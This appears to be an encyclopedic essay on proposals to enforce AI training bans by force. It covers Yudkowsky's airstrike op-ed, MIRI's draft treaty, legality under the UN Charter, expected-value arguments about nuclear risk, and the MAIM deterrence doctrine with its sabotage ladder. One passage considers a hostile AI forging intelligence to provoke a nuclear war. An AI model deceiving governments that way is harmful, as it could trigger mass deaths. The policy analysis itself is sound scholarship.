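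Historians still disagree about what the raid achieved. It destroyed the reactor and with it Iraq's most direct route to plutonium. But Iraq then ran a secret weapons program through the 1980s that international inspectors missed, and only the 1991 Gulf War and much more intrusive inspections ended it. Some historians think the raid bought valuable time, while others think it persuaded Saddam Hussein to start a serious weapons program, and both may be right. A government that lost a data center to an airstrike would have the same reason to hide the next one, and critics of AI treaties argue that small server clusters are harder to spot than nuclear facilities.

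### Harder cases

People in the debate also considered how the rule would apply to countries less menacing than Saddam Hussein's Iraq. If a small country stayed outside the agreement and trained a large model for medicine, it would have little protection under the op-ed's proposal, since Yudkowsky was willing to give up even his narrow exemption for biology if it complicated the ban. The coalition would then be killing people over a project that might be harmless, in a country that had never agreed to the ban. It could avoid this by letting the country train its model under inspection, but the country would then be accepting the coalition's rules to avoid being bombed.

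In another case, China and Russia agree to the ban and the United States refuses. The op-ed's rule makes no exception for the United States, so a Chinese strike on a data center in Texas would count as enforcement too. An American who would call that an act of war should expect other governments to see strikes on their own data centers the same way. The case is plausible. In a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, a commenter argued that the main obstacle to a treaty was a handful of people in the United States who were already ahead and wanted to extend their lead. Many of those who liked the op-ed probably pictured their own country making the threats, but Yudkowsky's reasoning seems to commit him to accepting the Chinese threat as well, as long as it was clear and the Chinese believed what they said about the danger.

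Yudkowsky's position is easier to defend when the state is building a lethal pathogen instead. If the pathogen could kill most of humanity, hardly anyone would check whether the state had joined the Biological Weapons Convention before deciding to stop it. Anyone who agrees with this accepts that striking a non-signatory can be justified, but the justification is self-defense, and the convention adds little to it.

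The comparison with AI depends on how sure the attackers can be. Scientists know that a pathogen can cause a plague, but they disagree about whether a large training run could produce something that kills everyone. Yudkowsky wanted states to be willing to act even earlier, while the cluster was still under construction. In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors made such intrusive demands that Saddam Hussein refused to comply, even though he no longer had an active nuclear program. Similarly, a country that turns inspectors away from a data center may be hiding a training run or ordinary military secrets.

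### What the UN Charter allows

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force under Chapter VII to maintain or restore peace. Under Article 51, a state may also defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs".

Governments could use the Security Council to make an AI rule binding on a country that never signed the AI treaty, because every UN member has agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council used this power in 2006, when it sanctioned North Korea for a nuclear test after the country had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution. The Council could therefore in principle authorize a strike on the small country with the medical model, but not on the United States or any country that one of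 the five chose to protect.

Without Security Council authorization, the coalition would have to claim self-defense. Training a model is not an armed attack, so the coalition would need a right to strike first. Lawyers distinguish preemptive strikes, made against an imminent attack, from preventive strikes, made against a danger that is not yet imminent. Forum writers usually called the op-ed's airstrike "preemptive", but a strike on an unfinished GPU cluster would ordinarily be preventive.

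Elgawari's *Preemptive Self-Defence in Public International Law* describes anticipatory self-defense as contentious, particularly where the threat lies in the future. The British government told Parliament in 2004 that international law permits force against an imminent attack but not against a more remote threat. Some jurists applied a similar test to Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025 and found them illegal, because the nuclear danger lay largely in the future. They also warned that the ban on force would mean little if each state could decide for itself when a future danger justified an attack.

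Since the September 11 attacks, some lawyers have argued for a looser test of imminence. They would also consider how much harm an attack could do and whether the defender would have another chance to prevent it. Yudkowsky's forecast fits this test well, since he expects a superintelligence to kill everyone and thinks nobody could intervene once it had escaped control. However, a government that shared Kennedy's fears about nuclear weapons could have made a similar argument for bombing half a dozen countries in the 1960s. The word "attack" is also a problem, because a state that built a superintelligence by mistake would not have meant to attack anyone, and Article 51 has no provision for accidents.

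The ban on force has no exemption for AI. Contributors to Just Security, an online journal of national security law, note that the International Court of Justice has applied the ban to all weapons, and they argue that most international rules are general enough to cover new technologies. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, September 2026) calls for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI in response to warnings from technology executives. States could agree on new law, but so far they have not created a right to bomb data centers.

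The Charter's ban on threats of force creates a difficulty for Yudkowsky. In 1996 the International Court of Justice concluded that threatening force is unlawful if using it in the same circumstances would be. If the airstrike would be illegal, announcing it in advance would be too. But he and his defenders rely on that announcement to make a strike predictable and, they hope, unnecessary.

### MIRI's draft treaty

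MIRI wrote the idea of enforcing a training ban by force into two draft treaties in 2025, one accompanying the book and the other a November version by Scher and colleagues. Their articles on force are nearly identical. MIRI admits in the book's draft that its drafters are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law.

In both versions, Article XII, on "Protective Actions", covers members and outsiders alike. If there is credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty's limits, or is about to start, a member may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips, or disable or destroy the hardware by military action. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, members must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker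 may not use the strike as a pretext for changing a government or taking territory. It must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it must stop once the threat is gone.

The draft treaty is much more careful than the op-ed. It includes the diplomacy and sanctions that Yudkowsky's defenders had assumed, and it sets limits that he had left out. Article XII has nothing like his sentence about running some risk of nuclear exchange. But the treaty gives outsiders no more choice than the op-ed did. Under the book's version, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. A country that leaves must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards.

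The op-ed mentioned a country "building a GPU cluster", while the draft requires activities aimed at superintelligence. But the book's version presumes that aim whenever somebody exceeds the training limits without authorization, so the country with the medical model could become a target if its training run was large enough, whatever it intended. Scher and colleagues do explicitly exempt safe, specialized uses of AI, such as self-driving cars, and want countries to keep access to them.

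In one respect the draft gives individual states more freedom than the op-ed did. Yudkowsky wrote about allied countries acting together, whereas Article XII lets a single member decide that the evidence is credible and strike, and the treaty's Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. In the November version, the Council's initial members are the United States and China, so if China thought an American strike unjustified, any Council procedure that required consensus would need American agreement. Scher and colleagues hope that disputes will be settled quickly enough for members to wait for a ruling, but acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security.

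The drafters justify this legally by citing Article 51 of the UN Charter and arguing that the scale and speed of the threat may require "pre-emptive actions". Members also agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate for it. That could keep an American strike on a third country from starting a war with China. But the country under attack hasn't agreed to this, and it could claim its own right of self-defense. Members can't waive the Charter's protection on its behalf, since the Charter takes priority over any other treaty.

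Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave military enforcement implicit. They made it explicit because they consider deterrence essential and think written conditions may prevent abuse. Earlier drafters emphasized cooperation more. The preamble to the treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) appeals to the UN's commitment to international cooperation and urges all states to help prevent AI catastrophes.

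The drafters' precedents include UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on its centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. These support the claim that states sometimes use sabotage and force to stop a weapons program. But Iran and Iraq were both members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iraq was also under binding orders from the Security Council, so none of these was a strike on a country for a program it pursued outside the treaty. North Korea, the drafters' example of a country that had left the treaty, faced sanctions, which they concede did not stop it from building weapons.

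### The book and its reception

"Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?", part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the same policy for general readers. It argues that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to defy a ban, because building a superintelligence would be suicide, and it notes that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. If some leader still failed to understand, it argues, the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain could make clear that they would defend themselves, and few leaders would want to test such a coalition.

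If one did, they write, signatories might have to use military force. They accept that this could lead to war if the other country escalated, and argue that saving the human race "ought to qualify" as a reason. They cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as evidence that "this sort of treaty and enforcement regime" has a precedent. The strike is a weak precedent for enforcing a treaty against a non-signatory, because no treaty authorized it and Iran had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

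Reviewers who knew the field gave the military clause less attention than the airstrike sentence had received in 2023. Kraus (2025), who had previously worked at the Center for AI Policy, reviewed the book for Lawfare, a law and national security site, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. He described the treaty's monitoring and its ban on research but did not discuss its use of force. He thought less drastic measures could also be valuable, especially if superintelligence turned out to be fairly easy to align. Scott Alexander, whose blog many people in AI safety read, described the plan as "more-or-less lifted from the playbook for dealing with nuclear weapons".

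A LessWrong writer replied to Alexander that the approach used for nuclear weapons would not work for AI. The great powers gave up little under the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they already had the bomb, whereas an AI ban would require them to give up something they badly wanted and did not yet have. Cheating on an AI ban would also bring a greater advantage. A country that secretly goes from 1,000 nuclear warheads to 1,800 gains little, but one that has 800 when everyone else has none might dominate the world. And China could hardly verify American compliance without inspecting data centers that the United States uses to spy on China.

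One reply was that the great powers also want to live. Even a power that hoped to cheat would prefer that smaller countries didn't build superintelligence. This makes an agreement against small outsiders more plausible than one that binds the great powers themselves. It also makes the arrangement look more like a cartel, which is how the skeptic saw the nuclear treaty.

Outside the field, The Spectator's *The end is nigh* was much harsher. The reviewer thought the plan would have a "huge chance" of starting a global thermonuclear war, and mocked the idea that China would not object if the United States attacked North Korea over AI research. Article XII would require China not to object, and China has had a defense treaty with North Korea since 1961.

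The argument resumed in 2026, after Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. A critic on LessWrong agreed that private violence was wrong but denied that international law could prevent extinction. The critic's main example was Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear warheads on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia seized part of the country in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022, and nobody sent troops to stop it. The critic concluded that rivals would not believe a threat to bomb data centers. A commenter replied that hardly anyone thought the war in Ukraine threatened humanity's survival, and that other countries would have done far more if they had.

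Arms control specialists have been considering much weaker agreements. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs and let each other monitor them, without capping AI capabilities. They would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. Daley notes that a real system would also need cooperation from other countries that host the relevant chips and cloud services. Even this deal depends on neither side expecting a small lead in AI to become permanent, because a government that did would have little reason to sign.

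## Whether the risk of nuclear war could be justified

Israel could bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor without fearing nuclear retaliation because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky made no exception for countries that did have them. A coalition that spared nuclear powers could not use force against the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, which are among the countries best able to build a large cluster. People who accepted an airstrike on a small country still had to decide whether they would accept one on Russia or China.

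### What Yudkowsky meant

Readers interpreted Yudkowsky's words about running "some risk of nuclear exchange" in three ways. Some thought he wanted the coalition to use nuclear weapons first. Others thought he wanted it to threaten nuclear-armed countries with conventional airstrikes, and a third group thought he wanted it to carry out those airstrikes even if the other side might respond with nuclear weapons.

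VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept researching the technology. On 31 March, Yudkowsky replied that his TIME piece had not suggested this. If a country outside the agreement was building a data center that might kill everyone on Earth, he wrote, the coalition should warn it and then destroy the building with conventional weapons, even if the country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. The other side would have to start any nuclear exchange. He still supported the taboo against first use and saw no reason to drop it to ban large GPU clusters. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he called that taboo one of the great triumphs of the postwar era and wrote that a conventional missile would be enough to destroy any data center.

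Yudkowsky's view that nobody would have misread the op-ed unless someone had first told them what to see in it seems too strong. In the comments on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, jacquesthibs's (2023) link post to the op-ed on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called Daniel_Eth defended the proposal but assumed that enforcement might include nuclear weapons, perhaps against hardened data centers. Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that Yudkowsky had never written that, and Daniel_Eth then retracted the remark.

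The wording supports Yudkowsky, since a country can run a risk of nuclear exchange without planning to start one. But he also specified that the allies running the risk should be nuclear powers, which naturally made people think of the allies' own weapons. He presumably specified this because a country is less likely to retaliate with nuclear weapons against a country that also has them.

### The ranking he did not explain

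In the sentence about running some risk of nuclear exchange, Yudkowsky also ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear war. When he quoted the sentence in his clarification, he replaced this ranking with an ellipsis and explained only the part about risk.

Yudkowsky's ranking of extinction as worse than nuclear war therefore stands as he wrote it. It is not a proposal to use nuclear weapons, and someone can hold this view while working hard to avoid both outcomes. But it suggests how much risk of nuclear war he would accept, which the phrase "some risk" doesn't specify.

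Yudkowsky was more explicit on Twitter. Asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can), he answered that there should be enough survivors to form a viable population, with room to spare and a sustainable food supply, because humanity would then still have a chance of reaching the stars. He later deleted the tweet because he worried that people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike. A LessWrong commenter had seen no evidence that he wanted a first strike, but still concluded that he would accept nuclear devastation, not just the risk of it, to prevent AGI. That is a fair reading of the tweet, and it means that VICE's headline was closer to his view than the article itself was.

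Another commenter answered that nuclear powers already make a similar trade-off. A government that cared only about the number of survivors would not fire back once enemy missiles were in the air, yet deterrence depends on its promise to do so. The first commenter replied that committing to something terrible to make a threat credible is different from preferring the terrible thing. Yudkowsky seems to have wanted the coalition to make a threat that would work, and also to have thought that carrying it out would be better than backing down.

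Yudkowsky wrote that if Britain, the United States and China believed large training runs carried some risk of annihilating humanity, they would not let Russia proceed with one, even if they knew that a strike on the Russian cluster would bring a nuclear reply. Someone who could accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear war might well refuse to accept a certain nuclear attack to prevent an extinction that was only possible.

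A coalition that strikes when it is certain of a nuclear reply shares responsibility for the result, even if it was right to strike. A commenter on *That Alien Message The Animation*, a forum post about an animated version of one of Yudkowsky's stories, complained that he implied "we should be willing to cause nuclear war to enforce his priorities". His defenders can object to the word "cause", because in his scenario the coalition destroys one building and the other government chooses to fire nuclear missiles, but that choice does not make the other government solely responsible.

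### The case for explicit warnings

Yudkowsky thought the danger of nuclear war was a reason to be blunt about airstrikes. In his example, Russia finishes its cluster because it expects the allies to back down, the allies bomb it anyway, and Russia has to carry out its nuclear threat. If Russia had known the allies would bomb the cluster, it might not have built it.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky replaces Russia with North Korea, which he says has around 50 nuclear bombs. In this scenario, North Korea steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. Yudkowsky argues that diplomats should sincerely tell its government that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that the two countries will destroy the data center with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. If North Korea refuses, he thinks they should carry out the strike. He doubts that North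 Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because it probably knows how that would end. But he would not let fear of those weapons prevent the strike, because he believes the data center would threaten all life on Earth.

Yudkowsky's position is easier to defend in the case of North Korea than Russia, partly because the two strongest powers are on the same side. North Korea's roughly 50 warheads could also kill millions of people in Seoul or Tokyo but could not destroy most of the world's cities, as Russia's thousands might. His confidence that North Korea would not retaliate is less convincing. A law it passed in 2022 allows it to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on important strategic targets, and it could decide that a secret data center was one.

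Yudkowsky also gave two historical examples of leaders who misread a warning. According to one account of 1939, Hitler read Britain's messages about Poland himself instead of having diplomats explain them, and mistook their polite language for willingness to compromise. Yudkowsky thinks Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait in 1990.

The example of Kuwait supports him up to a point. A week before the invasion, the American ambassador told Saddam that Washington had no opinion on his border dispute with Kuwait, and he may have concluded that the United States would stay out. But that November the UN Security Council gave him until 15 January 1991 to withdraw, and authorized force if he didn't. He could hardly have misunderstood that, but he stayed. An explicit warning can prevent a war that would start from a misunderstanding, but it is much less effective when a leader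 thinks the threat is a bluff or would rather fight than be seen to give in.

A public warning also binds the coalition that issues it. Yudkowsky wanted the commitment to be hard to abandon, but that would also make it harder to hold back when the coalition was wrong. If the coalition has announced that it will bomb any unmonitored cluster, and its intelligence about a particular building turns out to be weak, it must either strike anyway or show that its warnings are negotiable.

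### The case against brinkmanship

The forum user titotal published the most detailed criticism on 30 March, the day before Yudkowsky's clarification. *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy* (titotal, 2023) objected to brinkmanship, which means threatening a step that could lead to war to make an opponent give way. Titotal assumed that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten nuclear-armed countries with bombing. Yudkowsky confirmed this reading the next day, so his clarification did not answer the criticism.

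titotal reversed the usual roles. Suppose Xi Jinping announces that AI is an imminent threat to humanity, and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research. Otherwise China will launch airstrikes on data centers in Silicon Valley. titotal put the chance of American compliance below 1 percent. Washington would suspect a bluff, and would fear that giving in to one ultimatum would invite more, from China and from every other country that had seen it work. It would probably speed up its AI research in the hope of finding a defense against nuclear weapons, and start hiding its data centers. After six months, China would have to back down or bomb California. By then the risk of nuclear war would have risen, while the risk from AI would be no lower and perhaps higher.

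Yudkowsky proposed a treaty among many countries, not a sudden ultimatum from one. titotal acknowledged this, but thought the difference would disappear once a nuclear-armed country had refused to sign and negotiations had failed.

RobertM, who defended the proposal in the comments, replied that a blackmailer keeps making new demands, whereas the coalition would have one fixed demand, that no data center anywhere carry out training runs above a certain size. RobertM argued that officials in a world that had passed such a treaty would be more likely to understand this than officials in 2023. Daniel_Eth added that the coalition would offer rewards and penalties before it made any military threats.

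titotal answered by comparing two treaties that differ only in whether members promise to bomb data centers in nuclear-armed countries. The promise makes a difference only if a nuclear-armed country starts building, and then the members are back to issuing ultimatums. titotal did allow for one exception. If an AI trained on a cluster of the size used for GPT-4 had already killed millions of people, both sides might regard such clusters as worse than nuclear weapons, and the promise might work.

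This comparison leaves out the countries that the promise would deter from ever building, and those that would refuse to sign a treaty that in practice exempted nuclear powers. But the promise can have these effects only if people believe it, and they are more likely to believe it if they share the fear behind it. On that point titotal's exception is persuasive. A government that thinks superintelligence would kill its own people has a reason to comply apart from the threat, but one that thinks the danger is invented will see the threat only as an attempt by foreigners to keep it weak.

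Nuclear powers sometimes give way, as the Soviet Union did in 1962 when it removed its missiles from Cuba under American threats. But the missiles were not on Soviet soil, and in return John F. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. titotal's figure of less than 1 percent is plausible for an ultimatum about a country's own territory with nothing offered in return, but probably too low for a coalition that offered something. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed relying on threats between rival powers without a worldwide ban, and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

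titotal also argued that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have better options. Governments could spend billions or even trillions on alignment research and recruit the best people from every field. They could sanction a defiant country, try to cut off its internet access, or stop its supply of chips. The danger from AI would be lower in such a world, so there would be less to gain from brinkmanship.

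The commenter Larks replied that the world takes murder seriously and still sends armed police after murderers. David Mathers, another forum user, objected that this argument would justify state violence against any threat, whereas titotal had given reasons why force was a bad idea in this case. RobertM agreed that bombing would not be the first step, but argued that sanctions and diplomacy get part of their strength from what happens if they fail. That is often true of negotiations, but another commenter pointed out that most treaties depend on sanctions, or on each side's ability to stop complying if the other does, rather than on war.

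Few companies make advanced chips, so a coalition that controlled the supply could stop most countries from building a large cluster without attacking them. In Yudkowsky's North Korean example, the chips are stolen, so the supply controls have already failed. He would also say that money can't replace the decades he thinks alignment will take. However, a ban that held everywhere except in one country with a few thousand stolen chips would already have gained a lot of time, and the coalition might do better to keep isolating that country than to bomb it.

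titotal's moral objection came a few months after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors and had taken customers' money. Since then, people in the movement had repeatedly told each other not to do wrong for the sake of good ends. titotal thought it would be wrong to bomb a country like Uganda for building a medical AI in violation of a treaty it had never signed.

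RobertM compared building frontier AI to forcing other people to play Russian roulette, and argued that if experts agreed on a 10 percent risk of extinction, nobody could justifiably impose that risk on the rest of the world for an unrelated benefit, even a real one. RobertM also thought it unlikely that a poor country would innocently build data centers that it knew others would bomb. Daniel_Eth thought that using force against a country outside the treaty was not necessarily immoral once other means had failed, but added that governments had a history of using false claims about weapons of mass destruction as a pretext for war.

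Russian roulette is a fair comparison for building a dangerous AI, but also for the coalition's willingness to risk nuclear war to stop it. A nuclear exchange would kill people in countries that had neither built dangerous AI nor threatened anyone, and some would starve far from any target if smoke from burning cities ruined harvests. Those people have as much right to refuse the coalition's gamble as the developer's. Defenders of the strike can argue that the developer's gamble is worse, but they can't rely on the principle that nobody may impose such risks on others.

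The post's last argument was that a hostile AI could use the policy to start a nuclear war. If countries had promised to strike hidden clusters, titotal wrote, an AI that wanted to kill everyone could spread false evidence that Russia had one, much as false claims about weapons helped bring about the Iraq war, and wait for the coalition to strike. RobertM replied that in a world with such an AI everyone is already dead, and that a nuclear war would harm the AI too. Daniel_Eth found it implausible that an AI able to outwit all of humanity and survive without humans would need a nuclear war, let alone one over imaginary clusters.

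These replies hold for a superintelligence but not for weaker systems. Yudkowsky wrote in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, misused or out of control, could in theory have taken down the American power grid. Such a system might also be able to forge intelligence reports. It would have little reason to start a nuclear war itself, since it still depends on people for electricity and repairs, but a government or faction might use it to provoke a strike on a rival. People were also misled about Iraq in 2003 without AI. The argument is therefore better as a warning about false intelligence than about scheming AI.

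### Whether p(doom) was the crux

titotal thought it plausible that the proposal made sense for someone as sure of doom as Yudkowsky, and wrote for forum readers who were less sure. Under jacquesthibs's link post, a user called justsaying put it more strongly. If business as usual carried a 99 percent chance of doom, it would be worth massively increasing the risk of nuclear war. Below 20 percent, the plan was "absolutely insane".

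Earlier in the same thread, RobertM had told titotal that a similar response might be right even at 10 or 20 percent, and that anyone who denied this should do the math. Governments already accept small increases in nuclear risk for other goals, as they may have done by arming Ukraine. Bensinger thought that even a 15 percent chance of extinction should make people much more afraid of AGI than of nuclear war. On LessWrong, one commenter found it very odd to think that the difference between 10 and 90 percent could decide the matter, and thought it more likely that people disagreed about whether government involvement would help.

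None of them did the math in the thread, but a simple version is easy to set up. The policy is worth adopting if:

*fall in extinction risk > added chance of nuclear war × badness of nuclear war relative to extinction*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the policy adds 10 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war, and that a nuclear war is 0.3 times as bad as extinction. The added expected harm is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 times that of extinction, so the policy has to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 3 percentage points to be justified.

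A fall in p(doom) from 99 to 60 percent is 39 points and passes easily. A fall from 10 to 8 percent is 2 points and fails, but a fall from 10 to 4 percent is 6 points and passes. Two people who both put p(doom) at 10 percent can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how well the policy would work.

But p(doom) still matters, because it determines how effective the policy has to be. If p(doom) is 99 percent, the policy has to remove only about a thirtieth of the risk. At 10 percent, it has to remove almost a third. At 5 percent, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, it has to remove 60 percent. Anyone whose estimate is below 3 percent should reject the policy even if it would work perfectly.

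Even that threshold is too strict for someone nearly certain of doom, because the calculation counts the full harm of a nuclear war even in cases where AI would soon have killed everyone anyway. If the two dangers are independent and nuclear war does no further harm where AI kills everyone, someone who puts the risk from AI at 99 percent needs it to fall by only about 0.03 percentage points. The correction barely changes the result for someone who starts at 10 percent. A person who expects almost certain death has very little to lose, which explains why justsaying could call the plan insane and still think it reasonable for Yudkowsky.

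Even someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very likely can justify the policy only if it would reduce that risk. If titotal was right that an ultimatum would only make the target hide its data centers and speed up its research, the policy fails whether the risk is 10 percent or 99 percent, so titotal conceded more to Yudkowsky than the argument required. A LessWrong commenter who put the risk this century above 10 percent rejected the proposal for much the same reason, writing that bombing foreign clusters would not do much for AI safety.

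They also disagreed about the risk of war. In the exchange with Bensinger, justsaying asked how likely a large nuclear war would be if the United States bombed a Chinese data center, and how much of the risk from AGI the strategy would remove. Nobody in the thread estimated either. China, unlike Russia, has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Another user noted this promise but added that China could retaliate in other ways, such as by invading Taiwan, or drop the promise once under attack.

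The policy also adds less to the risk of nuclear war than the chance that a strike would lead to one, because a strike may never happen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 20 chance that a nuclear-armed country defies the ban and the coalition strikes it, and that half of such strikes lead to nuclear war. The policy then adds 2.5 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. The expected harm is 0.0075, and even the fall from 10 to 8 percent outweighs it.

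The calculation changes on the day of the strike. The coalition now faces a 50 percent chance of nuclear war, an expected loss of 0.15, so stopping that one cluster would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 15 percentage points. titotal thought the chance that any single cluster would cause the apocalypse was minuscule. A coalition that agreed might sensibly announce the policy but not want to carry it out when somebody defied it, and its opponents could predict this.

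Devin Kalish, who mostly thought the proposal fine, compared it to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Losing one member would be less bad than a global nuclear war, but the alliance accepts some risk of that war because a credible promise protects every member. The comparison supports the policy because if the coalition let one country break the ban, it would find it harder to stop the next. But NATO has spent decades making its promise believable, with troops and bases in the countries it would have to defend.

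Yudkowsky's imagined coalition has less of a credibility problem, because its members believe the cluster might kill them all and would actually prefer to strike. However, the threat's credibility depends on the governments' own estimates of the danger, not on his. If they privately put it at 5 percent, they will find it hard to convince Russia that they would accept nuclear war to stop one data center.

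### What the calculation leaves out

Several of these results depend on the figure of 0.3 for the badness of nuclear war, which no experiment could determine. A full exchange could kill billions of people, so someone who counts only those now alive might put it at 0.6 or more. At 0.7, the expected harm from the added war risk rises to 0.07, and even the fall from 10 to 4 percent is too small to justify it. Someone who cares mostly about future generations might put the figure at 0.05, since survivors could rebuild, and then the fall from 10 to 8 percent is enough. Yudkowsky's remark about survivors and the stars puts him in the second group.

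A nuclear war would also change the later risk from AI. One LessWrong commenter complained that people were treating nuclear war as a "reset button" for p(doom). The commenter argued that if governments fought one over alignment, survivors would hate the word "alignment" more than people now hate "eugenics", and countries would probably find it harder to cooperate. But the war might also destroy chip factories and delay advanced AI by decades. It is hard to know which effect would be larger, though both could matter more than small changes in the other numbers.

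The comparison also favors the policy because it is with doing nothing. If the world has already agreed to a ban, the bombing clause should get credit only for the risk it removes beyond what inspections, chip controls and sanctions would remove without it. Most of the fall from 99 to 60 percent might come from the treaty, and very little from the willingness to bomb Russia. The moratorium also has downsides. A LessWrong user who put the risk of ruin at about 1 percent thought that delaying AI might delay life extension and cause hundreds of millions of deaths, or even a billion.

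Some critics objected to reasoning this way at all. The day after the op-ed, Mathers wrote that it was time to take seriously the warnings against doing "crazy-sounding stuff" because a quick calculation favored it. He argued that people who know their estimate is far from other experts' should be cautious about extreme action, even if they have already adjusted for the disagreement. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky was making a recommendation to governments, which would also hear from experts closer to the middle, and that this was much less obviously wrong than acting on the estimate himself. A government that listened to those experts would probably arrive at an estimate much nearer 10 percent than 99, and would then need good evidence that threatening a nuclear power would remove much of the risk.

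## How strikes on data centers were later proposed as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, made a case for sabotaging rival AI projects. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data. Their case rested partly on the fear that a rival will build a very powerful AI and keep control of it. A government that puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5 percent may still fear this. They argued that the United States and China would each disable the other's AI projects rather than let the other gain a decisive lead, and that governments could turn this into a stable standoff. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

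### How MAIM works

If a rival builds superintelligence and loses control of it, every country is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may be able to dominate the others. A state that has fallen behind loses either way, so it has a reason to stop the project early. A government tempted to race for dominance should foresee this and decide that the race isn't worth starting.

The means of attack form an escalation ladder, from mild to severe. Spies first find out what the rival is building and where. Insiders or hackers may then tamper with the training to make the model worse, ideally without anyone noticing. The next step is open cyberattacks, for instance on a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant. Physical attacks on data centers follow, though Hendrycks and colleagues thought these would probably be unnecessary. Finally, the state threatens targets unrelated to AI.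 Escalating gradually gives the rival chances to back down, and the attacker may find that a mild measure is enough.

The trigger for sabotage is a "destabilizing" AI project, one that could upset the balance of power, though Hendrycks and colleagues did not define this exactly. Hendrycks later gave the example of thousands of AIs doing AI research with no people involved. He expected this to take months to produce a superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice and interfere. The threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended putting large data centers in remote places, as nuclear planners had once wanted to keep military bases away from cities.

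They did not think a voluntary moratorium would work. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they wrote. Yudkowsky would agree with that, but they thought this threat could restrain the great powers without a worldwide ban.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates MAIM as a forecast from MAIM as a recommendation, which are easy to confuse. The forecast depends on three claims: that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds artificial superintelligence (ASI), that China will therefore resort to sabotage, and that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The recommendation is to try to bring about a world in which both countries advance slowly and safely together under the threat of sabotage.

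The forecast depends on all three claims being true. If each were 70 percent likely given the ones before it (an illustrative figure), the chance of all three being true would be only about a third. The last claim is also nearly the opposite of titotal's 2023 argument that Washington would almost never give in to a Chinese ultimatum about its data centers.

*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the LessWrong post announcing *Superintelligence Strategy*, said that states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects, while a later version of the paper says they may threaten to. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) again wrote that capable nations would probably make such threats anyway, and that the right measures could stabilize them.

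### How it differs from the op-ed

In the op-ed, an alliance of signatories would carry out the strikes. Under MAIM, any state with the means can threaten any other, and in practice the United States and China threaten each other. An American could read the op-ed and picture only foreign data centers in danger, but endorsing MAIM means accepting Chinese threats against data centers in the United States.

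States can make such threats without a treaty, so the question of how a treaty could bind an outsider doesn't arise. Each state acts for its own security, as Israel did at Osirak. This is more straightforward than calling the strike enforcement, but it doesn't make the strike more lawful, because the UN Charter's ban on force applies with or without an AI treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote of projects that states perceive as imminent threats to their survival. A strike at that point would be easier to defend legally than one on a half-built cluster, though each state would judge for itself what was imminent.

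The two proposals also differ in what the attacker must give up. Yudkowsky's coalition would stop its own large training runs, including military ones, before it bombed anyone else's. Under MAIM, a state gives up its bid for a monopoly but keeps most of its other AI work, and Hendrycks and colleagues urged states to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI. A country threatened by Yudkowsky's coalition could object that it had never agreed to the ban, but the coalition would be following the same ban.

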